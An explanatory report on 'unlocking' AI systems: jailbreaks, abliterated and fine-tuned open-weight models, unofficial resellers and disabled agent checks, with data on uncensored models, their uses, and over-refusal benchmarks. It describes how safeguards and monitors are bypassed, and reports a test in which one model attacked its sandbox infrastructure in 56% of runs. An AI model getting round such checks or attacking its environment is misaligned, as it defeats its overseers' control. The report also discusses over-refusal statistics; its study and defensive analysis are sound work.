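# Unlocking and Modifying AI Systems: Security and Trust Trade-offs

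## What does it mean to unlock an AI system?

Unlocking an AI system means using it after removing, bypassing or disabling a safeguard. Safeguards are the limits that a developer builds into or around a system such as ChatGPT or Claude. For example, the system declines certain requests and follows instructions that the user never sees. Other programs scan conversations for signs of abuse, and the company can close accounts.

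People unlock AI systems in very different ways. One person words a request so that a chatbot answers what it would normally refuse. Another downloads a model that a stranger has altered to refuse almost nothing. Someone else buys access through an unofficial seller, and a programmer tells a coding assistant to run commands without asking first. All of this is sometimes called jailbreaking, a word that became popular among iPhone owners. The consequences differ because each method interferes with a different safeguard in a different place.

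### Where the limits sit

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets them in training, and they determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. Some safeguards are part of the weights. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, and the resulting habit is called a trained refusal. No line of code contains the rule, and the habit can fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new flagship model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote and ran those tests itself.

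The remaining safeguards are outside the weights. One is a set of standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which the developer places before the conversation. These instructions can change. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions automatically when a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware. Filters, which are separate AI models that check inputs and outputs, detect these attempts. Anthropic runs several filters at once, each checking for a particular harm, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply altogether.

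Account monitoring covers more than one conversation at a time. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then examines the summaries together, which can expose, for example, an automated propaganda campaign whose messages look harmless one at a time. At OpenAI, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts and trained staff then read the flagged material in context. They can disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and, where a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police. Users can appeal.

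The last safeguard is a permission check on agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running commands or editing files. The check happens after an agent decides on an action but before it carries the action out. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer that can reject an action, and with Astra it added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and pauses anything that looks unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may then have to review the action before the work continues. When other software calls the model directly, the task stops.

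Developers combine these layers because each of them can be bypassed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers in tests still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

### What is left after a download

Everything so far describes a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a provider's computers and which users reach over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and alter them, but the download does not include most of the layers around a hosted model.

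| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present; the developer can strengthen them in later versions | Present at first; anyone who holds the file can weaken or remove them |
| Standing instructions | The developer writes them and can change them mid-conversation | Whoever runs the model writes them, or leaves them out |
| Input and output filters | Run on the provider's computers, out of the user's reach | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds them |
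| Account monitoring | The provider sees the account and its conversations | None on a private computer |
| Permission checks on agents | Partly in the provider's service, partly in the program on the user's machine | Only in whatever program the user chooses |

When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it wrote in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it would then have no means of adding protections or revoking access. Businesses that wanted the protections of OpenAI's hosted products would in some cases have to build their own. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a downloadable filter model they could use, which sorts messages according to a policy its operator supplies. Operators who don't want a filter are unlikely to install it, however.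 OpenAI also filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons and similar dangers, out of the training data. This safeguard stays with the downloaded model, because removing the model's refusals does not by itself supply knowledge that the training left out.

Suppose a woman wants an AI model to summarise private letters on her own laptop, which has 16 GB of memory, so that she doesn't have to send them to any company. She chooses the smaller of OpenAI's two models, which has about 20.9 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, the file would be about 42 GB, too large for the laptop's memory. Quantization shrinks the file by storing the weights at lower precision, much as compressing a photograph loses fine detail. OpenAI stores most of this model's weights at just over 4 bits each. This reduces the file to 12.8 GiB, which the laptop can run.

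She gets the file from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish and download models. The largest is Hugging Face. Besides OpenAI's official copy, she may find copies from redistributors, people who repackage someone else's model, usually in quantized form for home computers, and republish it under their own account. If she wants the summaries in her own style, she could use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, in her case letters paired with summaries she likes. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. In this report, a modified model is a copy that someone other than the developer has changed, usually to remove refusals. She can't tell from the look of the file what kind of change was made.

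### Four kinds of unlocking

Jailbreaking a hosted model means using prompts to get it to do what its safeguards forbid. The model's weights don't change, and the effect normally ends with the conversation. The provider can see the whole conversation and the account it came from, and OpenAI lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among the uses it may prohibit. The provider can also stop a jailbreak from working. OpenAI retests its safeguards against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, so one that works this month may fail the next. The user doesn't have to trust anyone new, because the same company holds the conversation as before, but the jailbreak gives that company a reason to read it.

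A modified model has a permanent change in its weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey of safety-modified models on Hugging Face, distinguishes modification on this basis from jailbreaking, which providers may patch. When the model runs on a private computer, only the user sees the conversations. The download also leaves little public trace, because Hugging Face publishes download counts by repository rather than by person, and third-party copies do not always require the login that the original does. The developer cannot recall the file. The user can replace it with the official version, but this reverses the change only on that machine. Until then, the user relies on whoever altered the weights and anyone who redistributed them, who may be known only by an account name.

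Some companies could run modified models as a hosted service, and the host would then see everything users do with them. This was rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to many developers' models.

An unofficial seller or front end puts a third party between the user and a hosted model. A front end is a website or app that passes messages to someone else's model. Many are legitimate, and developers sell access for this purpose. Using one becomes unlocking when the third party removes a safeguard, for instance by letting in people the developer has banned or by writing standing instructions meant to loosen the model's restrictions. Account monitoring is the first safeguard to weaken. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* invites businesses to attach a scrambled identifier for each user but doesn't require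 it. Without identifiers, Anthropic receives many people's conversations under one business account and has a harder time telling who wrote what, while the seller can read all the conversations.

The developer can reverse this kind of unlocking by closing the seller's account, which cuts off every customer the same day. Customers can hardly tell from a chat window which model is answering, what instructions precede the conversation, or who keeps the messages, so they must trust what the seller tells them.

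Switching off an agent's checks removes the pause before an action but leaves the model and its refusals unchanged. In many agent programs the checks are a setting that the user can quickly turn back on, though doing so does not recover a file the agent deleted in the meantime. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the provider still sees the traffic and its monitors may still intervene, whereas no developer monitors a downloaded model.

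Here the user trusts the model's judgement on each action. The user also trusts the web pages and documents the agent reads, because the agent may follow instructions in them. Some models' judgement deserves much more trust than others'. OpenAI set a trap by giving agents a very hard hacking exercise and the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Because the exercise called for hacking, the 56% does not estimate how often an office assistant would misbehave. But the results show that two models from one company, a short time apart, can need very different amounts of supervision.

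These kinds of unlocking can be combined. A person can run a modified model as an agent with the checks off, and then no refusal, provider or approval prompt will stop the agent from carrying out a bad instruction on the computer. An authorised unlock is separate from all four kinds. In this case, the developer itself loosens safeguards for users it has chosen, as OpenAI does for some cybersecurity work with Astra.

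### Where the word comes from

For most of the iPhone's history, owners could install apps only from Apple's App Store, after Apple had reviewed them. Jailbreaking meant exploiting a software flaw to gain full control of the phone. Owners did it to install apps Apple had rejected, to change how the phone looked and behaved, or to use it with another carrier, and some did it to get paid apps for free. Jailbreaking smartphones was legal in the United States, as Scientific American's *Apple Warns Against Jailbreaking Following Evasi0n Hack* explained, but Apple considered it a breach of its licence. By August 2015, it was far less necessary than it had once been, according to The Next Web (2015).

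Apple warns in its *iPhone User Guide* that jailbreaking removes security layers that protect personal information. Apps may crash, and services such as iCloud, iMessage and Apple Pay may stop working. A later official update can leave the phone permanently inoperable, and Apple may decline to service it. Apple has a commercial interest in its store and gives no frequencies for these problems, so the list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

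In July 2015 WeipTech, an amateur group of Chinese iPhone enthusiasts, began investigating reports of purchases that account holders had never made. It found a server whose database held 225,941 entries of stolen Apple account data. The security company Palo Alto Networks named the malware behind the theft and traced how it worked in *KeyRaider*. The malware hid in add-ons for jailbroken phones, read login data as it passed between the phone and the App Store, and sent the password to the thieves. Two of the add-ons then used the stolen accounts to give their users paid apps for free. At least one victim found his phone locked, with a ransom message on the screen.

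WeipTech copied only about half of the entries before the server's administrator noticed, and it tested only some of the passwords, so the number of working accounts is less certain than the reported total. The malware spread through repositories on a fan site where any registered user could upload software, and it did not infect phones that hadn't been jailbroken. Over 67% of the stolen accounts came through one popular uploader, who had repackaged existing tools with the malware inside. He denied it, but Palo Alto Networks found at least 77 infected items among his uploads.

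### How far the comparison holds

"Jailbreaking" an AI model usually means getting around its restrictions with a clever prompt, but the term better fits running a modified model. A phone's owner has the device, and Apple cannot simply take it back after a jailbreak. Running a modified model is much closer to jailbreaking a phone, because the user has the model, the change lasts, and the maker is not involved. The user of a hosted model has only an account, and a clever prompt changes nothing on the provider's computers.

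A jailbroken phone may miss official updates, but a modified model has no such updates to miss, because downloaded weights do not update themselves even if nobody has altered them. The phone still has a manufacturer that knows the product and can fix later versions. A modified model has no equivalent, because its original developer did not make the change, and the person who did owes the downloader nothing beyond what a licence or a sense of duty might require.

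Apple's layers also protected the owner's passwords and photographs from hostile software, whereas a model's refusals restrict what it will write. Removing those refusals does not in itself give anyone access to the computer. Among AI safeguards, the permission check on an agent is closest to the protections lost when a phone is jailbroken, because it controls access to the user's files.

The comparison with KeyRaider applies best to trust. Its victims wanted a useful add-on and got it from a stranger whose uploads nobody checked. Someone choosing among redistributors on a model hub is in roughly the same position. The add-ons that handed out free apps resemble unofficial sellers of suspiciously cheap access to a hosted model, because the sellers' customers cannot see whose account is being charged.

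Apple's warnings deal almost entirely with harm to the phone's owner. Many AI safeguards protect people who never use the system, such as the target of a fraud or a violent plan, and a user who unlocks the system cannot accept the risks for them.

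## Who makes modified models, and what are they used for?

Most people who run a modified model did not make it. They download it from Hugging Face, usually without needing an account, as Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* explains. Often, one person has removed the model's refusals and another has redistributed the file.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched the model hub Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 known makers of uncensored models. This produced 17,727 repositories, each of which usually holds one model. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest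 were blends of several models or collections of training data. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels by hand, so their error rate is unknown.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts belonging to "producers", its term for the people who remove the refusals. Of these accounts, 61% had published a single model. Some producers are companies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025), a study of these models in cybercrime, describes security firms that publish their own series of models for offensive hacking work.

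At least 1,011 other accounts belong to redistributors, who take files from producers' public pages and repackage them. Only 24% of producers also repackage models, and 10a Labs saw no sign of explicit coordination between the two groups. The largest redistributor runs a request page with about 3,000 discussions and converts models by a partly automated process, so the people who run it may know very little about what a producer did to a particular model. Dishonest uploaders also use Hugging Face. A scan in November 2026 found five malicious models there, some of them advertised as uncensored, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026).

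Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone published 36%. The second-largest picked models by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored". The third belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, so the modified ones are a by-product.

Production is far more scattered, and it has become much easier. One common method is abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress the internal signal that produces refusals. This took some knowledge of how language models work inside until late 2025, when a programmer released a tool that does it with a single command. Journalists at the Financial Times used the tool to strip the refusals from a Meta model in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, as they reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.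 The programmer's stated motive is political. He told NPR that he objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month at that rate. That leaves more than 150 a month not attributed to the tool, still well above the old average. Some of those may also have been made with it, since 21% of all the originals carry no information about how they were made. The number of producer accounts also grew, from about 640 to more than 1,055.

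Producers work with whatever capable models are available. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new modified models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025. The share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to any preference for Chinese ones. Producers also favour small models, and 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion weights, a size many laptops can run.

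### Why deleted models stay in circulation

If a producer or Hugging Face deletes a model, any compressed copies stay online because they are in other people's accounts. 10a Labs puts the average at 2.4 copies per original, but popular producers have many more. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies. Without that producer, the average falls to just under two, and many obscure models may have no public copy at all. Deleting one of those models could prevent access by anyone who hasn't already downloaded it.

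Compressed copies of modified models are about as unlocked as the models they came from. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to compressed copies and to the modified models they were made from. The copies answered 68% of the requests without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they came from, a small difference in a sample of only twelve copies.

Lin and colleagues found copies of 3,826 of the models they had identified, about a third, on five model hubs besides Hugging Face. Most were on two Chinese-language hubs. Many users never visit a hub directly and instead download models from the catalogue of Ollama, a program that runs them on a home computer.

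Hugging Face removes some modified models but leaves others up. The account of the second-largest redistributor, with its 936 copies, disappeared after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that other copies of those models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, which its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other modified models stayed up, including one said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, which relays an investigation by the publication Transformer. Lin and colleagues attribute the uneven removal partly to Hugging Face's reliance on users to report models.

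10a Labs infers that acting against a few redistributors would reduce the supply of modified models more than acting against hundreds of producers. That seems right in the short run, but redistribution is largely automatic, so someone else could take it over. Several of the big redistributors also convert ordinary models, which their users would lose too.

### Why the totals differ

Published counts of modified models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. The counters were not counting the same things.

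| Who counted | Up to | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-model repositories that matched words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, blends and training data | 12,360 |
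| The automated tool's creator, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with his tool | Over 3,500 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Transformer, in 何 | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or with the tool's name | Over 6,500 |

Copies make the largest difference to the totals. About two thirds of the 10a Labs total and three quarters of Lin and colleagues' total are compressed versions of other models. The 3,471 originals are the better starting point for estimating how many separate models people have unlocked, while a total that includes copies is better for estimating how many files are available.

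Search terms matter as well, since "roleplay" finds models tuned for fiction, whose refusals may be intact. Lin and colleagues instead started with models and datasets already labelled as censored or uncensored, and trained software to infer the status of others from their family relations, such as the data a model had trained on. Their category covers any model without proper safeguards, so it includes models that never needed unlocking because their developers hadn't trained them to refuse. The five most downloaded models on their list are all original releases by their developers, the French company Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, and account for about a third of all downloads in the study.

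A count also goes out of date quickly when producers publish hundreds of models a month. Finally, the creator of the automated tool has reason to prefer a large number. His figure is hard to reconcile with data from 10a Labs, which imply that producers had made roughly 800 originals with the tool by early March 2026. He may be including compressed copies, or models that 10a Labs missed.

All these totals are small compared with the more than 2 million models that Hugging Face held in September 2025. The 8,608 in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* come to about 0.4% of them.

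### Downloads are not users

The repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding the 10% with no available figure. One unmodified Alibaba model had 38.4 million at the same time. The tool's creator claims 13 million downloads for models made with it.

None of these numbers measures how many people use modified models. The count rises each time someone runs a model on a new laptop or a newly rented computer, so one person can be counted many times. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, adds that bots and automatic software tests inflate the figures, particularly for small models, which most modified models derive from. The figures can also undercount use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and downloads from other hubs don't appear at all. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relied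 on Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates, because the public counts are less precise. Still, *The ATOM Report* found that public download counts follow the same trends as other measures of use, so they are a reasonable guide to which models are popular.

Downloads are concentrated among a few sources. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of downloads and twenty received 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers, which must be a mistake, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, and the top twenty alone received more than 60%. 10a Labs, citing an earlier draft, reports the 60% as a share of models instead of downloads.

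One of Sokhansanj's findings appears to contradict the importance that 10a Labs gives to redistributors. Quantized files made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. The 10.1% is probably too low, however, because the largest account in the data, which 10a Labs classes as a redistributor, alone received 21.5% of all downloads. Sokhansanj inferred quantization from labels and treated unlabeled files as uncompressed.

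### Paid services

Companies that host modified models for paying customers rely on the same chain of hobbyists. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, some mainstream and some advertised as uncensored. 10a Labs found that Venice had commissioned one of the uncensored models from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of modified models, who removed the refusals from a Mistral model. Venice reports that the modified model refuses 2.2% of requests. Community redistributors then produced 73 repackaged versions, as they would with an amateur's model. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software, 77 projects use this model or connect to Venice's service, and at least one is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers promoted on criminal forums. Venice also sells access to a model that someone altered with the automated tool.

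In September 2026 another company, Abliteration.ai, began selling access to a modified GLM-5.3, which customers can use in a web browser or connect to other software. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the service is meant for security testers whose work ordinary models refuse to help with. Customers can add their own filters. The company says it is working to prevent violent uses, but it had no robust identity checks at launch.

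Hosted services matter most for large models. Adam Hadley, who directs the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism, argues in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that the strongest open-weight models are too large to run on home computers, but that their size stops limiting access once somebody hosts a version stripped of its safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Gizmodo that the Abliteration.ai release should be a wake-up call for American policymakers.

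### What modified models will answer

Researchers know much more about what modified models will answer than about what people ask them. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, such as writing a script for a phishing attack on elderly people. Three of the requests used simple jailbreaks, and the rest were plain requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged the answers, and Sokhansanj's own judgments of compliance matched GPT-5's 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300 answers.

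The gap is large, but the comparison is imperfect. A partial answer counted as compliance. Some requests were unsafe only under Chinese law, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. One poorly trained model complied with 39% of requests, which raised the average for the unmodified group. The other four unmodified models complied with 18% or less. The five unmodified models also did not include the originals of all 20 modified ones, so part of the difference may come from the underlying models.

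Lin and colleagues avoided this last problem by testing modified models against the ones they came from. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from 13% to 68%. Across the whole sample, models they classed as uncensored answered 69% and the others 23%. Their method was cruder than Sokhansanj's, because software searched each response for 227 typical refusal phrases and counted a request as answered if it found none, even if the response was useless. Two AI models then scored how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5, and the averages were above 4 for the uncensored models and below 2 for the rest.

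Hadley's organisation tested 27 models on requests connected with terrorism. Two of them were downloadable versions without refusals, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley's group designed and graded this pilot itself, and Hadley wants developers to test, before releasing a model, how easily people can remove its refusals. The Financial Times and the AI safety company Alice tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. According to 何, Anthropic found that a version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards complied with every harmful request in a test.

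These results leave little doubt that the modifications work, and they also show that ordinary refusals are weaker than many people assume. Across all 27 models in Hadley's pilot, only 57% of responses were full refusals. When the person asking claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42% without any change to the models. For some requests, then, a modified model saves a malicious user only the small effort of persuading an unmodified one.

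Compliance also doesn't guarantee useful help. Hadley's group found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a competent person could find through web searches. The article doesn't give separate results for the two modified models, so it can't show how much extra help resulted from the missing refusals.

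### What people do with them

The tags that producers give their models are one indication of demand. Lin and colleagues sorted these tags by purpose, and a model could have more than one. The most common purpose was uncensored content in general, with 5,056 models, followed by erotic role-play with 3,446, while offensive cybersecurity had 413. People can have lawful reasons for wanting most of these models, and security researchers and police have uses for the hacking models too.

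10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a modified model. About 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. Developers seem to care more about how easily they can install a model than about how many models exist. Most of the applications are obscure. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of about seven each.

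10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, 25%, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues judged 14 of 229 GitHub applications malicious, about 6%. Lin and colleagues' verdicts are more reliable, because two security professionals read the projects and had to agree, whereas GPT-5 alone labelled those in the 10a Labs study. The two teams also defined "malicious" differently. All 14 of Lin and colleagues' cases were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and one of them imitated Hitler. 10a Labs included hacking, fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which is a very loose category. It labelled the other 75% ambiguous, whereas Lin and colleagues judged most of the applications they examined to be benign. The 25% is best read as a rough upper estimate of the share of projects built for harm, and it doesn't measure whether anyone used them to cause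 harm.

The evidence about commercial sites is firmer. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web services ran on models they classed as uncensored. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The best-documented case is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It offered two Dolphin models under new names, which hid their origin from customers. Users had created role-play characters involving child sexual abuse. After the company banned such characters and began to remove them, some users disguised theirs as adults playing children.

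The same team searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned these models. About 20 advertised applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale. WormGPT's sellers claimed that it ran on GPT-J-6B, an early EleutherAI model that wasn't trained to refuse requests, so a criminal service doesn't necessarily need a modified model.

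The evidence on violence and fraud is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or scam followed. CTC Sentinel reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which an AI system gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but doesn't say whether any involved a modified model.

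Some cases would be hard to detect because no provider keeps a record, so investigators would have to seize a private computer to learn what its owner had asked a modified model. Hadley adds that arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct, and the automated tool has existed only since late 2025.

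## What do people gain by removing the limits?

People unlock AI systems for many reasons, including curiosity. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a week. About 28% had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had deliberately refused, roughly two thirds of those whose chatbot had ever turned them down. They cited entertainment, testing the limits and getting specific information about equally often, and only about half mentioned information. The 28% probably includes people who just rephrased an innocent question, because the survey asked about the behaviour rather than relying on the word "jailbreaking".

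People who run models on their own computers have other motives too. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open-weight models at home. Members resented safety filters, which they compared to a dull knife, and some wanted models without them for horror stories or erotic role-play. They also wanted privacy, lower costs and a model that would not change without warning. A downloaded model can offer all three without having its refusals removed. One researcher coded the discussions, and the team picked the threads with the most comments, so the study helps identify motives but gives little evidence of how common each one is.

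### How often models refuse harmless requests

A model trained to decline dangerous requests may also decline harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal, and they measure it by collecting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many a model declines.

XSTest, an early collection, had 250 handwritten requests, and its creators traced many wrongful refusals to individual alarming words. OR-Bench later raised the number to 80,000 by using software to rewrite prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that, in August 2026, none of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused more than 2.8% of XSTest. Jordan also tested the models on seven other sets of requests that their creators considered harmless, and refusal rates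 on some of them were much higher.

| Test set | Harmless requests | Lowest refusal rate among the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0% | 1.3% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 100 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

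On FalseReject, Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 15.7% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 26.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.1%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model from 2025, refused 45.2%. These refusals are real failures, but the rates don't show how often an ordinary user meets one, because the hardest test sets consist of requests chosen to provoke refusals. In the British survey, 58% of respondents said a chatbot had never refused them a task.

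The table counts only refusals that the models wrote themselves, but filters outside the model can also stop harmless requests. Across the eight sets, Anthropic's filter stopped 517 harmless requests to Opus 5, while the model refused about 320. Filters intervened far less often with the other five models. Opus 5 users may therefore blame the model for a block that came from the filter.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Jordan had two AI models from other companies read every answer and counted a refusal only when both agreed. A cheaper method, searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% over the whole collection, which included harmful requests, compared with 20.9% from the judges. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving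 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%. Lin and colleagues also relied on such phrases when testing modified models, so their results could contain similar errors, though hardly enough to explain the large differences they found.

Someone whose open-weight model keeps wrongly refusing requests can often just switch to another one. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a law office could run on its own machines to keep case files confidential. Alibaba's Qwen 3 refused 21 of 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench about subjects such as violence and crime. The researchers then asked all four models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments in English, French and German. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 19.0% of the paragraphs, while Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 4 never refused more than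 0.5% in any language.

In the same tests, Llama's refusal rate rose to 40.3% overall and 69.0% in English when the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. The rate for Apertus, a Swiss model, rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. A lawyer who follows the usual advice to explain who is asking can therefore get less help. Switching to Gemma or Qwen would have solved this problem without any unlocking, provided their summaries are as good, which the researchers did not test.

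### Security staff

People who defend computer systems complain that AI models refuse to help them because they have to discuss attacks in the same words that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that American student teams sent to AI models while defending live systems against professional attackers in a national competition. The models declined 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those for help with system hardening (closing off weak points in advance) and 34.3% of those for help with analysing malware. They declined none about reading logs.

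Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. Those rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, so they account for a small part of the 291 refusals. The overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than a list of words did. As with the lawyers, an explanation didn't help. Models refused students who said they were authorised 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

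These rates are rough for several reasons. All three models date from 2024. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases, and in a check of 200 answers, the software flagged 50% as refusals while human readers flagged 35%. The researchers also counted every refusal as wrongful because every student was in a sanctioned competition, but a model can't detect that. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a cautious developer might well want its model to refuse that request from a stranger.

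Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can use tools without safeguards. This is plausible, but they did not test whether modified models make defenders more effective. According to SC Media, some security companies see value in unlocked models for advanced red-teaming, in which hired specialists imitate an attacker, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model for the job.

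Leaving a hosted model can also mean giving up some capability. Open-weight models trail the strongest hosted ones by less than a year, and security researchers told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that defenders who use the strongest models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers with open-weight ones. A defender who switches to a modified model gets fewer refusals but a weaker assistant. One who qualifies for a developer's verified-access programme may avoid that trade-off.

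### Work with harmful material

Safety researchers have the clearest need for a model without refusals. Refusals can hide what a model can do, so a developer that tests only the original version may underestimate what a stranger could get from an altered copy. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in dangerous capabilities between the two versions the "safety gap". The team removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and tested their knowledge of biochemical and cyber threats. The gap widened as the models got larger. Measuring it required altered models, which the team made itself so it didn't have to trust an unknown producer.

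Police and counterterrorism staff might benefit for a similar reason. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that law enforcement could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI safety company Alice, mentioned catching criminals as another use. Both described possible uses and gave no results.

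Refusals can distort the work of people who study or record violence. In one project, researchers used AI models to pick out themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. According to *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), the models refused 44% of requests on average, even though the researchers had explained their purpose. Most refusals occurred because the models treated the survivors' accounts as too graphic. Explicit language and African American English also led to refusals, and passages containing one racial slur were almost always refused, even when the speaker was not using it as an insult. Much of what the survivors said was therefore left out of the analysis, and readers who weren't told about the refusals would not know whose accounts were missing.

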